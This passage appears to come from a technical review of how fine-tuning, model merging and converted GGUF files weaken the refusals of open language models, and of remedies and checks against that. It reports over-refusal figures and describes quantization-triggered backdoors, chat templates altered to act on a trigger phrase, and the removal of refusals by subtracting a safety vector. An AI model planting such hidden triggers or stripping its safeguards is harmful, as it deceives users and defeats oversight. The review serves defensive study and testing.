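Peng found that the original Llama-2 answers about 0.2% of these requests. Better settings therefore prevented about 72% of the damage from Dolly and 57% of the damage from Alpaca. Smaller learning rates and more examples per update both helped. LoRA also helped, lowering the share of requests that Llama-2 answered after training on Dolly to 3.7%. But the paper reports only one LoRA result, so it doesn't show how the high learning rates that wrappers recommend for adapters affect refusals.

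The "usual settings" were a learning rate of 0.00002 and 8 examples per GPU. By default, TRL uses the same values but also limits the size of each update. When Kim and colleagues added such a limit, Llama-2's figure fell from 16.0% to 9.6%.

The improvement looks smaller on harder requests. On WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, the best settings lowered Llama-2's rate of harmful replies only from 57.5% to 48.9%. Results on AdvBench may also understate the harm from training on some datasets. Kim and colleagues found that training on ORCA, another instruction collection, left the AdvBench rate at zero. When Lyu and colleagues trained the same model on OpenOrca, an open collection of the same kind, the rate rose only to 2.1% on AdvBench but from 2.75% to 36.25% on DirectHarm4.

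The AdvBench figures come from matching replies against a list of phrases that includes "illegal" and "Hello!". A harmful reply that contains the word "illegal" would therefore count as safe. However, a language model's ratings moved in the same direction.

Findings on how longer training affects safety conflict. At a low learning rate, Kim and colleagues saw harmful compliance fall from 15.6% to 8.6% with more epochs. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that safety mostly worsened in the first epoch or two and then recovered. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, harmful compliance stayed high or kept rising over five epochs. A maintainer can't yet choose a default number of epochs on safety grounds.

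Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue the opposite on theoretical grounds in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*. They derive limits on how much safety a model can keep as it improves at a new task. These limits depend partly on how similar the safety data and the task data are. Both positions can be true if poor settings reduce safety more than learning the task requires.

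### The safety basin

Peng and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for why small learning rates help. They take a model's weights θ, choose a random direction d and measure

f(a) = S(θ + a·d),

where S is the share of 80 AdvBench requests that the altered model answers. They scale d to the size of each layer, so a = 0.1 adds a change one-tenth as large as the layer's own weights.

In four models with 7 to 8 billion weights, S stayed low while a was small, then rose almost in a single step. Peng's team calls the flat region the safety basin. Scores on knowledge tests declined gradually from the centre, so a model outside the basin can still be fluent and capable, and ordinary quality tests won't show that it has left. Kim and colleagues similarly found that random noise of a certain size removed Llama-2's refusals while its general score fell only slowly.

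On this account, fine-tuning is harmless as long as the weights stay inside the basin. Training on 100 harmful examples moved Llama-2's weights out of the basin. When Peng and colleagues added 100 safe examples to the harmful ones, the weights stayed inside and the model answered 0.2% of harmful requests.

The basin is less useful for predicting how a particular fine-tune will turn out. In a space of billions of weights, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the few directions that control refusals, so the basin can be narrow in the direction that training takes even if it is wide in random directions. Kaya saw this on a smaller scale, where real rounding errors shifted refusals much more consistently than random errors of the same size.

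Peng and colleagues also propose a score, VISAGE, which averages the model's safety over the region around it. Llama-2 scored 85 and Vicuna 73. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, Llama-2 was slightly safer, answering 85% of harmful requests while Vicuna answered 89%. Two models with such similar results are weak evidence that VISAGE predicts how much safety a model keeps after fine-tuning.

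### Training without the safety prompt

Fine-tuners normally use the same prompt format in training and in use. Lyu and colleagues recommend breaking this habit for safety prompts, the system prompts that tell a model to avoid harmful answers. Their rule is to train without the safety prompt and add it when the model goes into service. The table gives the percentage of DirectHarm4 requests answered:

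| Safety prompt | Llama-2-7B, GSM8K | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GSM8K | Llama-2-7B, OpenOrca |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 11.0 | 22.8 | 36.3 |
| In training and in use | 18.1 | 27.0 | 21.5 |
| In use only | 1.1 | 4.5 | 2.5 |

With the safety prompt, the originals answered less than 1%. On GSM8K, both models did worst when the safety prompt was present throughout. Replacing it with a different safety prompt after training didn't undo the damage.

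A likely reason is that fine-tuning with the safety prompt weakens its association with caution, while leaving the prompt out of training preserves more of that association. GSM8K has 7,473 training problems, so over six epochs Llama-2 was trained about 45,000 times on the safety prompt followed by a direct answer, and never on the prompt followed by a refusal. Lyu and colleagues say their understanding of the mechanism is still quite limited.

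The rule reduced accuracy on GSM8K, where Llama-2 scored 30.0% with the prompt used only at inference, compared with 33.5% with the prompt used during both fine-tuning and inference. It did not reduce accuracy on OpenOrca, and scores on two science tests were higher.

The format of the training data also affects safety. TRL accepts bare text without chat markers. When Lyu and colleagues trained and used Llama-2 in a bare format, the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 11.75% before training to 40.1% after. With chat markers, it rose from 2.75% to 11.0%.

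A wrapper could follow the rule by leaving safety prompts out of training and saving the safety prompt as the template's default system prompt. But an application that sends its own system message would usually replace that default, and a server that shortens long conversations might cut it.

### Remedies during and after training

The most direct remedy is to mix safety examples, harmful requests paired with refusals, into the training data. Lyu and colleagues added 2,483 of them to GSM8K. With no safety prompt, Llama-2's rate of harmful responses on DirectHarm4 fell from 11.0% to 0.25%. The examples helped less against requests of a different form. On 100 mathematics problems that ended in a harmful request, the rate fell from 22% to 14%, compared with 4% for the original model. Training without safety examples and adding a safety prompt only afterwards brought the rate to 5%. This test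 is narrow because all 100 problems were variations on a single harmful request.

Safety examples can also increase over-refusal. Kim and colleagues tested A-GEM, which adjusts any training update that would worsen the model's performance on safety examples. Llama-2 then answered only 0.6% of AdvBench requests, but its score on harmless prompts written like jailbreaks was 67.6, compared with 80.5 after ordinary fine-tuning. A wrapper's maintainers would also have to choose which requests deserve a refusal, and that choice would affect every model trained with the defaults.

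Such methods usually minimise a weighted sum of the task loss and the average safety loss. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) objects that an average can hide serious failures. If nine refusals become slightly firmer and the tenth turns into full compliance, the average may not change. The paper's method instead limits the share of safety examples on which the model gets worse. The paper reports fewer such regressions and better task performance than with the weighted methods.

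Safe LoRA needs no safety examples. It subtracts the base model's weights from the chat model's and treats the difference as the direction of safety training. After fine-tuning, it projects each layer's adapter onto that direction and replaces the adapter with the projection if their cosine similarity is below a threshold. For example, if the safety direction lies along the first of two weights and the adapter changes the weights by 0.3 and 0.4, the projection keeps only the 0.3. The cosine similarity is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, so Safe LoRA replaces the adapter at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.5.

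*Recent Advances in Attack and Defense Approaches of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes Safe LoRA as a one-line patch to LoRA, which would make it easy for a wrapper to adopt. The results are less reliable than that suggests. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared the most accurate version from each method:

| Model and data | LoRA: accuracy / harmful (%) | Safe LoRA: accuracy / harmful (%) |
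| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 68.5 / 6.9 | 67.8 / 3.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 72.8 / 8.5 | 79.1 / 6.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Science10k | 55.4 / 10.8 | 47.4 / 8.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Science10k | 74.1 / 3.6 | 69.9 / 6.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, Science10k | 77.7 / 5.7 | 75.9 / 9.7 |

The harmful share was higher with Safe LoRA in five of the 16 combinations of model and task. The two methods' best versions could come from different epochs and adapter settings, which may explain some of these reversals. The safety direction also captures more than safety, because a chat model differs from its base model in following instructions as well as in refusing. Safe LoRA can't run if the developer never published a base model.

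Another approach protects the first few tokens of a reply, since a refusal usually begins there. Training normally raises the probability p of each token in the example reply. The constraint multiplies the update for a token by

2 / (1 + (p/p₀)^β),

where p₀ is the probability under the original model and β is large for the first few tokens and small for the rest. Once training has tripled a token's probability, a β of 2 shrinks further updates to a fifth of their size, while a β of 0.1 leaves them at 95%. The model can learn new content but keeps its old way of starting a reply.

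Applying the constraint takes extra computation because the training program needs the original model's probabilities. The constraint also suits some tasks badly. In ARC, the whole answer is one letter, so it would slow training on the token that the user wants to change. It also offers little protection when an attacker writes the start of the reply, as in Kaya's forced-start test.

Weight averaging gave the lowest AdvBench figures in the comparison of settings above. Kim and colleagues keep a running average θ̄ of the weights during training,

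θ̄ₜ = η·θ̄ₜ₋₁ + (1 − η)·θₜ,

and use the average as the final model. It needs no safety data, only memory for a second copy of the trained weights. Llama-2's score on harmless jailbreak-style prompts also stayed at 80.0, so the gain doesn't seem to come from over-refusal. A stronger average can interfere with learning, though. At η = 0.4, Llama-2 answered no harmful requests, but its score for conversation quality fell from 4.5 to 3.3 out of 10.

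The formula doesn't explain the result. With the paper's preferred η of 0.25, the original weights' share of the average drops to a quarter after one step and below 0.1% after five. The average is then almost identical to the latest weights, so a model using it should refuse about as often as the latest model. Perhaps the experiments mixed in the original weights at every step, which would keep pulling the model back toward them. Anyone adding the method to a wrapper would first have to find out how the experiments computed the average.

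Unsloth's guide already suggests a simpler kind of averaging to counter overfitting. Halving α after training gives W + ½(α/r)BA, the midpoint between the original and fine-tuned models. Users have to do this by hand, and the guide recommends it to improve quality.

Repairs can also be made after training, but only if someone notices that the model needs them. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach et al., 2026) adjusts a fine-tuned model to make harmful replies less likely while keeping its task performance the same. Q-realign restores refusals during quantization, and merging the model with a safer one is a third option.

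### A refusal test after training

TRL lets users attach their own code to the training loop, so a wrapper could run a short refusal test after each epoch. The test would have to work on models that can no longer hold a conversation. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring the perplexity of the replies as well as their safety, because high perplexity is a sign that the judge may be rating nonsense. For a model that answers only with option letters, they suggest rewriting the harmful requests as multiple-choice questions.

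Fine-tuning can also appear to make a model safer or less safe depending on the questions and the judge. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than the original on one of the study's four question sets and less safe on another. As training on Alpaca progressed, Llama Guard flagged fewer of the smallest Llama's replies as harmful, but a second judge measured more compliance.

Maintainers comparing default settings need several training runs for each, because a single run could make a worse default look better by several points. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Llama models trained for four epochs on the same data with the same settings complied with 73% to 82% of harmful requests, depending on the random seed and the sampling.

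## Merging models

Unlike fine-tuning, merging can weaken a model's refusals without anyone choosing training data. It also needs no graphics processor. Merging applies the same arithmetic to all the weights, including those behind refusals, so the result depends heavily on which models someone combines.

### Averages, task vectors, SLERP, TIES and DARE

Linear averaging combines the corresponding weights of the parent models:

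θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + …,

where the shares w add up to 1. Suppose a model has only two weights. Safety training changes the second one, and another team trains the same base model on mathematics, which changes the first:

| Model | First weight | Second weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Chat model, after safety training | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Mathematics model | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Average of the chat and mathematics models | 0.70 | 0.40 |

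Safety training had raised the second weight by 0.40, and the average keeps only 0.20 of that increase. The refusal rate will not necessarily fall by half, because refusals fail abruptly outside the safety basin that Peng and colleagues described. Keeping half of a safety change could therefore preserve nearly all refusals or very few.

Task arithmetic works with the changes instead. It subtracts a common starting model θ₀ from each parent to get a task vector, τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀, and adds the vectors back:

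θ = θ₀ + w₁τ₁ + w₂τ₂ + …

The shares no longer have to add up to 1. With both at 1, the example gives 0.90 and 0.60, which keeps both changes in full. But if the user names the chat model as the starting model θ₀, the mathematics model's task vector becomes 0.40 and −0.40, because that model never had the safety change. Adding this vector in full then erases the safety training.

TIES is meant to keep task vectors from cancelling each other. It sets the smallest entries of each vector to zero, then, for each weight, picks the sign with the larger total magnitude and averages only the entries with that sign. If two task vectors change the same weight by +0.40 and −0.10, a plain average gives +0.15, while TIES gives +0.40 and discards the −0.10, even if it came from safety training.

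DARE sets a random share p of each task vector's entries to zero and divides the rest by 1 − p, which keeps the expected change the same. At p = 0.5, a change of 0.40 becomes either 0 or 0.80. DARE-TIES then resolves sign conflicts as TIES does.

SLERP follows an arc between two models instead of a straight line:

θ = [sin((1 − t)φ)/sin φ]·θ₁ + [sin(tφ)/sin φ]·θ₂,

where φ is the angle between the two sets of weights and t is the second model's share. Fine-tuning usually changes weights so little that the arc is almost straight. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, measured cosine similarities above 0.99987 in every layer between their fine-tuned models and the original. The merging program they used, mergekit, treats anything above 0.9995 as a straight line, so its SLERP and linear merges came out nearly identical.

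### What mergekit copies by default

Mergekit is an open-source program that reads a configuration file and writes the merged model. Its documentation, *Tools for merging pre-trained large language models*, lists the main fields. The user names a merge method, the models or ranges of layers to combine, and a base model if the method needs one. Other fields set how much each model contributes, the number format, the tokenizer and the chat template.

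If the user leaves out the tokenizer and template fields, mergekit copies the tokenizer files from the base model, or from the first model listed if there is no base. This can cause problems in task arithmetic, where the base is often the version from before chat training. Many such versions have no chat template, so the merged model may lack one even though its chat-trained parents need one. Depending on the server, chat requests would then fail or be formatted incorrectly. Any default system prompt in a parent's template would also be lost.

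### Merging with a parent that lacks safety training

Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues tested several popular merging methods in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (2024) and found that a misaligned parent could compromise a merge whose other parents were aligned. They proposed generating examples of both safety and the task, then choosing how much weight to give each parent so that the merged model did well on both. This method treats refusal as another skill to preserve, so someone has to supply data for it.

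In a later experiment, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, 2025) merged the instruct versions of several models with their unaligned base versions, varying the base version's share step by step. Such merges are useful because they partly correct the overconfidence common in instruct models, and they can also raise accuracy. An equal merge of the two Gemma-3-12B versions scored 44.1% on MMLU-Pro, a hard knowledge test, compared with 42.4% for the base version and 39.8% for the instruct version.

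For the safety check, they used ToxiGen, a hate-speech test on which higher scores are safer, and WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous knowledge on which lower scores are safer:

| Share of instruct model | Gemma-3-12B, ToxiGen | Gemma-3-12B, WMDP | Qwen2.5-7B, ToxiGen | Qwen2.5-7B, WMDP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% (base) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 30% | 43.2 | 57.8 | 58.0 | 60.8 |
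| 50% | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 70% | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 90% | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 100% (instruct) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

Merging 10% of the base model into the instruct version lowered Gemma's ToxiGen score by 28 points, about two-thirds of what it had gained from instruction tuning. Qwen lost its entire gain. But a SLERP merge with 90% of Gemma's instruct version still followed 76.2% of the instructions in IFEval, a test of checkable instructions, compared with 77.1% for the instruct version and 19.4% for the base model. A publisher who tested only helpfulness would have seen almost no difference between the merge and the instruct version.

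WMDP scores changed little, which is unsurprising because the instruct versions started with about as much hazardous knowledge as the base versions.

Neither test measures refusals, however. WMDP is multiple choice. In the standard ToxiGen task in the software that Hu and colleagues used, the model labels statements as hateful or harmless, so the scores probably reflect how well it recognises hate speech. Gemma's base version and its first three merges all scored exactly 43.2%, as one would expect if they gave every statement the same label. The sweep is good evidence that a small share of base weights can disrupt safety-related behaviour, but it doesn't show how many harmful requests the merges would answer.

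### Is the base model a safety floor?

Hu and colleagues argue that these merges add no new risk because the base model is already public. They call it a "safety floor", meaning that any merge with the instruct version must be at least as safe as the base model.

The paper's results don't quite support the assumption that a merged model's harmful abilities lie between those of its parents. All nine Qwen merges scored 1.0 to 2.5 points below the Qwen base on ToxiGen, and all nine Gemma merges answered more WMDP questions correctly than either parent. These differences are small and may be noise. But the paper's main finding is that a merge can be more accurate than both parents, so its harmful abilities could also fall outside their range.

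The comparison also leaves out how much more useful a merge is than a base model, which often continues a question instead of answering it. If a merge follows instructions nearly as well as the instruct version but has lost part of its safety training, it could give more practical help with a harmful request than either parent.

The argument is more convincing for deliberate misuse. Anyone who wants an uncensored model can make the same merge from public files or fine-tune the base, so publishing the merge saves them little work. It doesn't cover a user who chose the merge for its accuracy and expected it to refuse the same requests as the instruct version.

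### Merges that kept their safety scores

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, had much better results. They trained five variants each of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on different mixtures of examples of helpful, honest and harmless replies, then merged the five. They compared the merges with single models trained on all the data at once. SALAD-Bench measures safety and OR-Bench measures over-refusal, and higher scores are better on both:

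| Model | Llama, SALAD-Bench | Llama, OR-Bench | Mistral, SALAD-Bench | Mistral, OR-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original instruct model | 91.2 | 27.0 | 78.1 | 74.7 |
| Plain average | 91.7 | 41.5 | 81.5 | 72.9 |
| TIES | 89.1 | 29.1 | 82.2 | 81.1 |
| DARE-TIES | 92.2 | 36.9 | 82.3 | 81.9 |
| RESM (the paper's own method) | 89.9 | 69.3 | 84.3 | 80.3 |
| Best data mixture | 92.1 | 50.1 | 81.9 | 75.3 |

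Across 13 merging methods, Llama's SALAD-Bench score fell by at most 3.2 points, and every Mistral merge was safer than the original.

The likeliest explanation for the difference is that all five parents descended from the same instruct model. If each parent is θ_chat + Δᵢ, their average is

θ_chat + w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + …,

and the safety training in θ_chat stays at full strength. In a plain average, the fraction of a safety change that survives is the combined share of the parents that have it. That fraction is a half in the two-weight example and all of it in Yang's experiment. A parent that descended from a chat model but lost its refusals in fine-tuning counts as an unsafe parent here, because its Δ contains the damage.

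This explanation still needs a controlled test, since the studies used different models and safety measures. An experimenter could train two mathematics models, one from the base model and one from the chat version, and merge each with the chat version. If ancestry is the cause, only the merge using the base-trained model should lose many refusals.

Yang and colleagues conclude that merging balances the three goals better than mixing the data does. That holds for their most elaborate method, RESM, but not for plain averaging, which had a lower overall gain than the best data mixture on both models. RESM's 15% overall gain on Llama is the average of relative gains in helpfulness (1.4%), honesty (8.8%) and harmlessness (34.7%), so it mostly reflects harmlessness. The harmlessness gain comes entirely from less over-refusal, and Llama's SALAD-Bench score fell by 1.2 points.

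### Refusing harm and recognising it

Even when both parents learned something about safety, a merge may keep only one of the lessons. Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B-IT once to sort medical prompts into four levels of harm, using a dataset called CARES, and once to refuse jailbreaks. They then merged the two models in equal shares:

| Model | Harm level correct (%) | Jailbreaks refused (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
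| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Trained to classify | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Linear merge | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| SLERP merge | 12.9 | 81.2 | 80.5 |
| TIES merge | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |
| DARE-TIES merge | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |

All four merged models still refused jailbreaks, but they became much worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. They refused 19% to 27% of harmless requests, compared with 7% for the original model. A tester who counted only refused jailbreaks would approve all four.

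The two task vectors were almost perpendicular, so they did not cancel each other out. Choudhary and colleagues attribute the collapse to the difference in the vectors' lengths. The refusal vector was four to five times as long as the other in every layer, partly because its training set had about 262,000 examples, compared with 9,000 for the other. TIES favours large entries, and it used the refusal vector's sign in 73.5% of the sign conflicts.

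To test this, they retrained the refusal model on 9,000 examples and merged again. The DARE-TIES merge then classified more prompts correctly (20.0%) and refused far less often (29.2%), as the explanation predicts. But linear averaging still classified only 10.5% of prompts correctly, so the amount of data can't be the whole cause. The retrained model was also weaker at refusing before the merge. Scaling the original task vectors to equal length would be a cleaner test.

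The claim that the merges lost the ability to recognise harm is less well supported. Guessing among four levels should be right about 25% of the time, but the original Gemma scored 0.3%, so most of its replies probably weren't valid labels. The merges may also have refused or answered in another format instead of giving a label. Either way, someone who merges a guard model with a chat model could end up with a guard that no longer labels anything.

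### Adding refusals back

Since task vectors can be added, they can also repair a fine-tuned model. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, proposed RESTA, which computes

θ = θ_tuned + γ(θ_chat − θ_unsafe).

Here θ_unsafe is a copy of the chat model fine-tuned on 100 harmful answers. Using this copy instead of the base model keeps most of the chat model's general helpfulness out of the difference. With γ at 0.5 and DARE applied to the fine-tuning changes, the average share of harmful replies to the team's own 550 questions fell from 33.6% to 12.2% for Llama-2 models with adapters. For models with all weights fine-tuned, it fell from 22.2% to 4.3%, compared with 2.2% for the original model. The harmful training examples came from some of those 550 questions, but the method also reduced harmful replies on three other question sets. Task performance fell by an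 average of 2.4% with adapters and 0.5% with full fine-tuning.

SafeMERGE changes only the layers that seem to need it. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, first train a second adapter on refusals. They then apply Safe LoRA's cosine test to each layer of the task adapter. If a layer falls below the threshold, they replace it with

α·(task adapter) + (1 − α)·(safe adapter),

with α usually between 0.6 and 0.9. For Llama-2 this changed 28 of 64 adapter layers. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies on DirectHarm4, followed by accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems:

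| Model | Fine-tuned | Safety examples in training | RESTA | SafeMERGE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 27.8 / 27.4 | 7.5 / 26.0 | 7.5 / 24.9 | 7.5 / 27.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.3 / 78.2 | 12.5 / 77.4 | 11.9 / 74.2 | 8.8 / 78.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 25.3 / 70.1 | 13.7 / 72.7 | 18.8 / 60.7 | 8.2 / 72.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.1 / 77.0 | 12.5 / 77.8 | 18.3 / 56.3 | 10.1 / 78.4 |

SafeMERGE did best overall, although mixing 2,500 safety examples into the training data achieved most of the improvement without merging. However, the fine-tuner can merge after training and reuse one safe adapter for every task model built on the same original model.

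RESTA looks much worse in tests by Djuhera and colleagues than in those by its inventors, Bhardwaj and colleagues. It erased nearly all the benefit of fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, leaving its GSM8K score close to the original model's 54.6%. Djuhera and colleagues couldn't get the harmful dataset used in the earlier tests, so they used others. They also tried DARE settings that kept at most half of the entries, whereas Bhardwaj and colleagues kept 70%, and found that accuracy fell as more entries were dropped.

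The merging method also matters for repairs. Djuhera's team found linear merging the most reliable. When they used TIES inside SafeMERGE, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell to 56.7% and 15.5% of its replies were harmful, slightly worse than the original's 14.2%.

Both repairs require more than the merging arithmetic, which for SafeMERGE runs on an ordinary processor. RESTA requires someone to build a deliberately unsafe model. SafeMERGE requires a safe adapter and, like Safe LoRA, normally the base version of the original model. Djuhera's team chose most settings for SafeMERGE using the same benchmarks on which they report results, though a check with separate data for one model gave nearly the same threshold.

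Neither study tested over-refusal. Three of the four SafeMERGE models gave fewer harmful replies than their originals, so they may also refuse harmless requests more often. *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (2024) reports that standard merging methods failed to resolve the conflict between improving safety and avoiding over-refusal.

A simpler repair suits specialist models that never had safety training. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues) interpolates between the task vectors of a specialist model and an aligned one, and reports safer models that keep their expertise. Conversely, a safety vector can be subtracted to remove a model's refusals, as *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

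### Testing a merge

Mergekit does not check safety by default. Its main configuration fields do not include test prompts or a minimum refusal rate, and it merges models with incompatible safety training the same way it merges any others. SafeMERGE and RESTA are separate research code that a user has to find and run.

Testing a merge takes more work than testing a quantized build, because a merge has no single original to compare it with. The tester has to run the same harmful and harmless requests through the merge and every parent, each with its own chat template. If the merge answers harmful requests and one parent also answers most of them, that parent is probably the cause.

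## Converted files altered on purpose

The changes described so far were mostly accidents, or removals that a publisher announced. A publisher can also alter a model in secret.

Anyone who runs a third-party build has to trust at least the developer, who trained and tested the original model, and the converter, who made the downloaded file and could have changed any part of it. The developer's reputation therefore doesn't show that the build is safe. Fogel (2025), in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, points out that people assume a model with thousands of downloads is safe because others are using it. But those earlier users may have made the same assumption, and few of them would notice a change whose effects appear only in rare situations.

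### Honest converters and dishonest ones

A build can be harmful even if the converter did nothing wrong. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model can behave well at full precision and badly once quantized with LLM.int8(), FP4 or NF4. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to nine GGUF formats, including Q4_K_M. In such an attack, the publisher of the full-precision model is dishonest, and the converter may be an unsuspecting volunteer. The risk mainly concerns fine-tuned and merged models from little-known publishers.

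Someone converting a model can also add harmful behavior that the original doesn't have. Fogel and colleagues tested this by altering only the chat template, using 18 models and four server programs (llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang). Ordinary requests got normal replies, but when a request contained a chosen phrase, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. Hugging Face's automated scans raised no warning about the altered files.

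### Testing the build itself

The most direct defence against quantization-triggered behaviour is to test the quantized file. In one experiment, Egashira and colleagues measured how often jailbreaks succeeded against four altered models. The figures are percentages:

| Model | Untouched original, 16 bits | Altered model, 16 bits | Altered model, Q4_K_M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 20.0 | 4.3 | 92.0 |
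| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.3 | 0.0 | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.7 | 14.7 | 93.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6.0 | 8.0 | 93.7 |

A tester who checked only the 16-bit files would have found the altered Llama models safer than the untouched ones. A general knowledge test wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because quantization changed the altered models' scores by at most 1.4 points. Testing the Q4_K_M build with just 20 jailbreak prompts would probably have exposed it. In Kadadekar's audit, ordinary rounding to Q4_K_M barely changed refusal rates, so a jump of 75 points is too large to mistake for rounding error.

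Such a test finds only the behaviour it checks for. In the 2024 experiments, one altered model wrote secure code 82.6% of the time at full precision and 2.8% of the time at 8 bits. Others refused up to 39.1% of ordinary instructions, or mentioned a fast-food chain in up to 74.7% of their replies. A test of harmful requests could miss all of these. The tester also has to repeat the test for each build, since an alteration may affect only some formats.

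Testing is much less likely to catch a template that is triggered by a particular phrase. If one request in 10,000 contains the phrase, a test with 1,000 prompts has about a 10% chance of including it. Even then, a single strange reply among 1,000 would hardly change the average.

Converters can also try to prevent quantization-triggered behaviour by adding a little random noise to the weights before rounding. When Egashira and colleagues did this to an altered Phi-2 model, the share of the 8-bit build's code that was secure rose from 18.5% to 97.5%, with no loss of programming ability. Ten times as much noise lowered the build's score on a programming test from 43.6 to 13.8. The right amount also depends on the model. In the 2025 experiments, the level that suited Qwen2.5-3B made Llama-3.1-8B noticeably worse. A converter would have to find the level by trial and then retest refusals, because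 random noise alone changed refusal rates by several points in some of Kaya's builds.

### Comparing a build with the developer's files

A checksum is a short code computed from all the bytes in a file. If a download has the same SHA-256 checksum as the developer's file, the two are identical for all practical purposes. Comparing checksums can reveal a corrupted download or a swapped file, but it can't show that a third-party GGUF build came from the original, because conversion changes the bytes.

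If the model card describes the build in enough detail, users can rebuild the file from the original weights and compare the two files, which can reveal whether the converter changed the weights. But the files could match exactly and still produce behaviour triggered by quantization, because an honest conversion produces it too.

Templates are easier to compare because they are readable text and converters usually copy them whole. Fogel and colleagues released a program that shows line by line how the templates in two GGUF files differ, so an added condition stands out. Users need to read the template from the file they will run. In 2025, Fogel found that Hugging Face's website displayed only the template from the first GGUF file in a repository, even though the other files could contain different ones.

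Templates can also differ from the model developer's without malicious intent. The PyPI page for *ggufdoctor*, a template checker, reports a September 2026 survey by its developer of 400 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories, with at most two per publisher. Of the 185 repositories that had a usable source model, 26 produced a different prompt from the source model's in at least one test conversation. Twenty of the 26 differed when the conversation involved tools. The 26 included Qwen's own GGUF release of Qwen2.5-3B.

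Converters change templates to work around software faults or add tool support, and some organisations add their own safety rules. Model developers also revise their templates. A change log reproduced by Palo Alto Networks lists several corrections to the official Gemma 4 template, so a converted file whose template differs from the official one may only have an older copy. A difference is a reason to read the template, but it is weak evidence of tampering.

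The survey compared finished prompts, which works better for finding accidental changes because it avoids false alarms about differences in coding style. Comparing the template's text line by line is better for finding tampering. A template that reacts only to a certain phrase would probably produce normal prompts in all ten of the survey's fixed conversations, but a line-by-line comparison would show the extra code.

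Often the original model isn't available to compare with the converted file. Of the 215 repositories the survey had to leave out, 71 named no base model and 59 named one that no longer exists on the hub.

Using another AI model to review the template has not worked well so far. *BadTemplate* (2026) reports that GPT-4o missed the vast majority of altered templates and caught none of those made for three of the test datasets. GPT-4o was released in 2024, so current models may do better.

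### Official builds and signatures

When a developer publishes its own converted build, users don't have to trust a separate converter. Someone who downloads OpenAI's own 4-bit gpt-oss files, for example, has to trust only OpenAI. This protects against tampering by a redistributor but not against the developer's own mistakes, such as the mismatch in Qwen's release. It also doesn't help when an unknown fine-tuner publishes both the original model and the GGUF build.

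A digital signature lets users confirm who published a file even if they got it from somewhere else. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. It works in three steps:

1. The publisher computes a checksum for every file in the model and puts them in a list.
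2. The publisher signs the list with a private key.
3. The user recomputes the checksums and verifies the signature with the matching public key.

A GGUF file contains both the template and the weights, so changing one character of the template makes the signature check fail. A signature is also stronger than a checksum on a download page, because an intruder who replaces the file could also replace the checksum but can't sign the new file without the private key.

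Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how publishers can sign models without keeping a long-lived key. The publisher gets a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model, and a public log records the signing. A company that watches the log can notice if a rogue employee releases a model in its name.

Adoption of model signing is uneven. NVIDIA signs every model in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Model Signature Verification*, but users have to check the signatures themselves. The company's server software automatically verifies only checksums. OpenSSF describes a prototype for Google's Kaggle hub that signs models during upload, with no extra work for the publisher. Fogel and colleagues point out that GGUF files generally circulate without signatures.

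A signature identifies the publisher but doesn't show that the model is safe. A dishonest publisher can sign an altered model, and Google (2025) notes that the guarantee holds only if nobody has compromised the system that trained the model. The developer's signature also doesn't apply to a converted file. Whoever converted the file can sign it, but then the user knows only which account made it.

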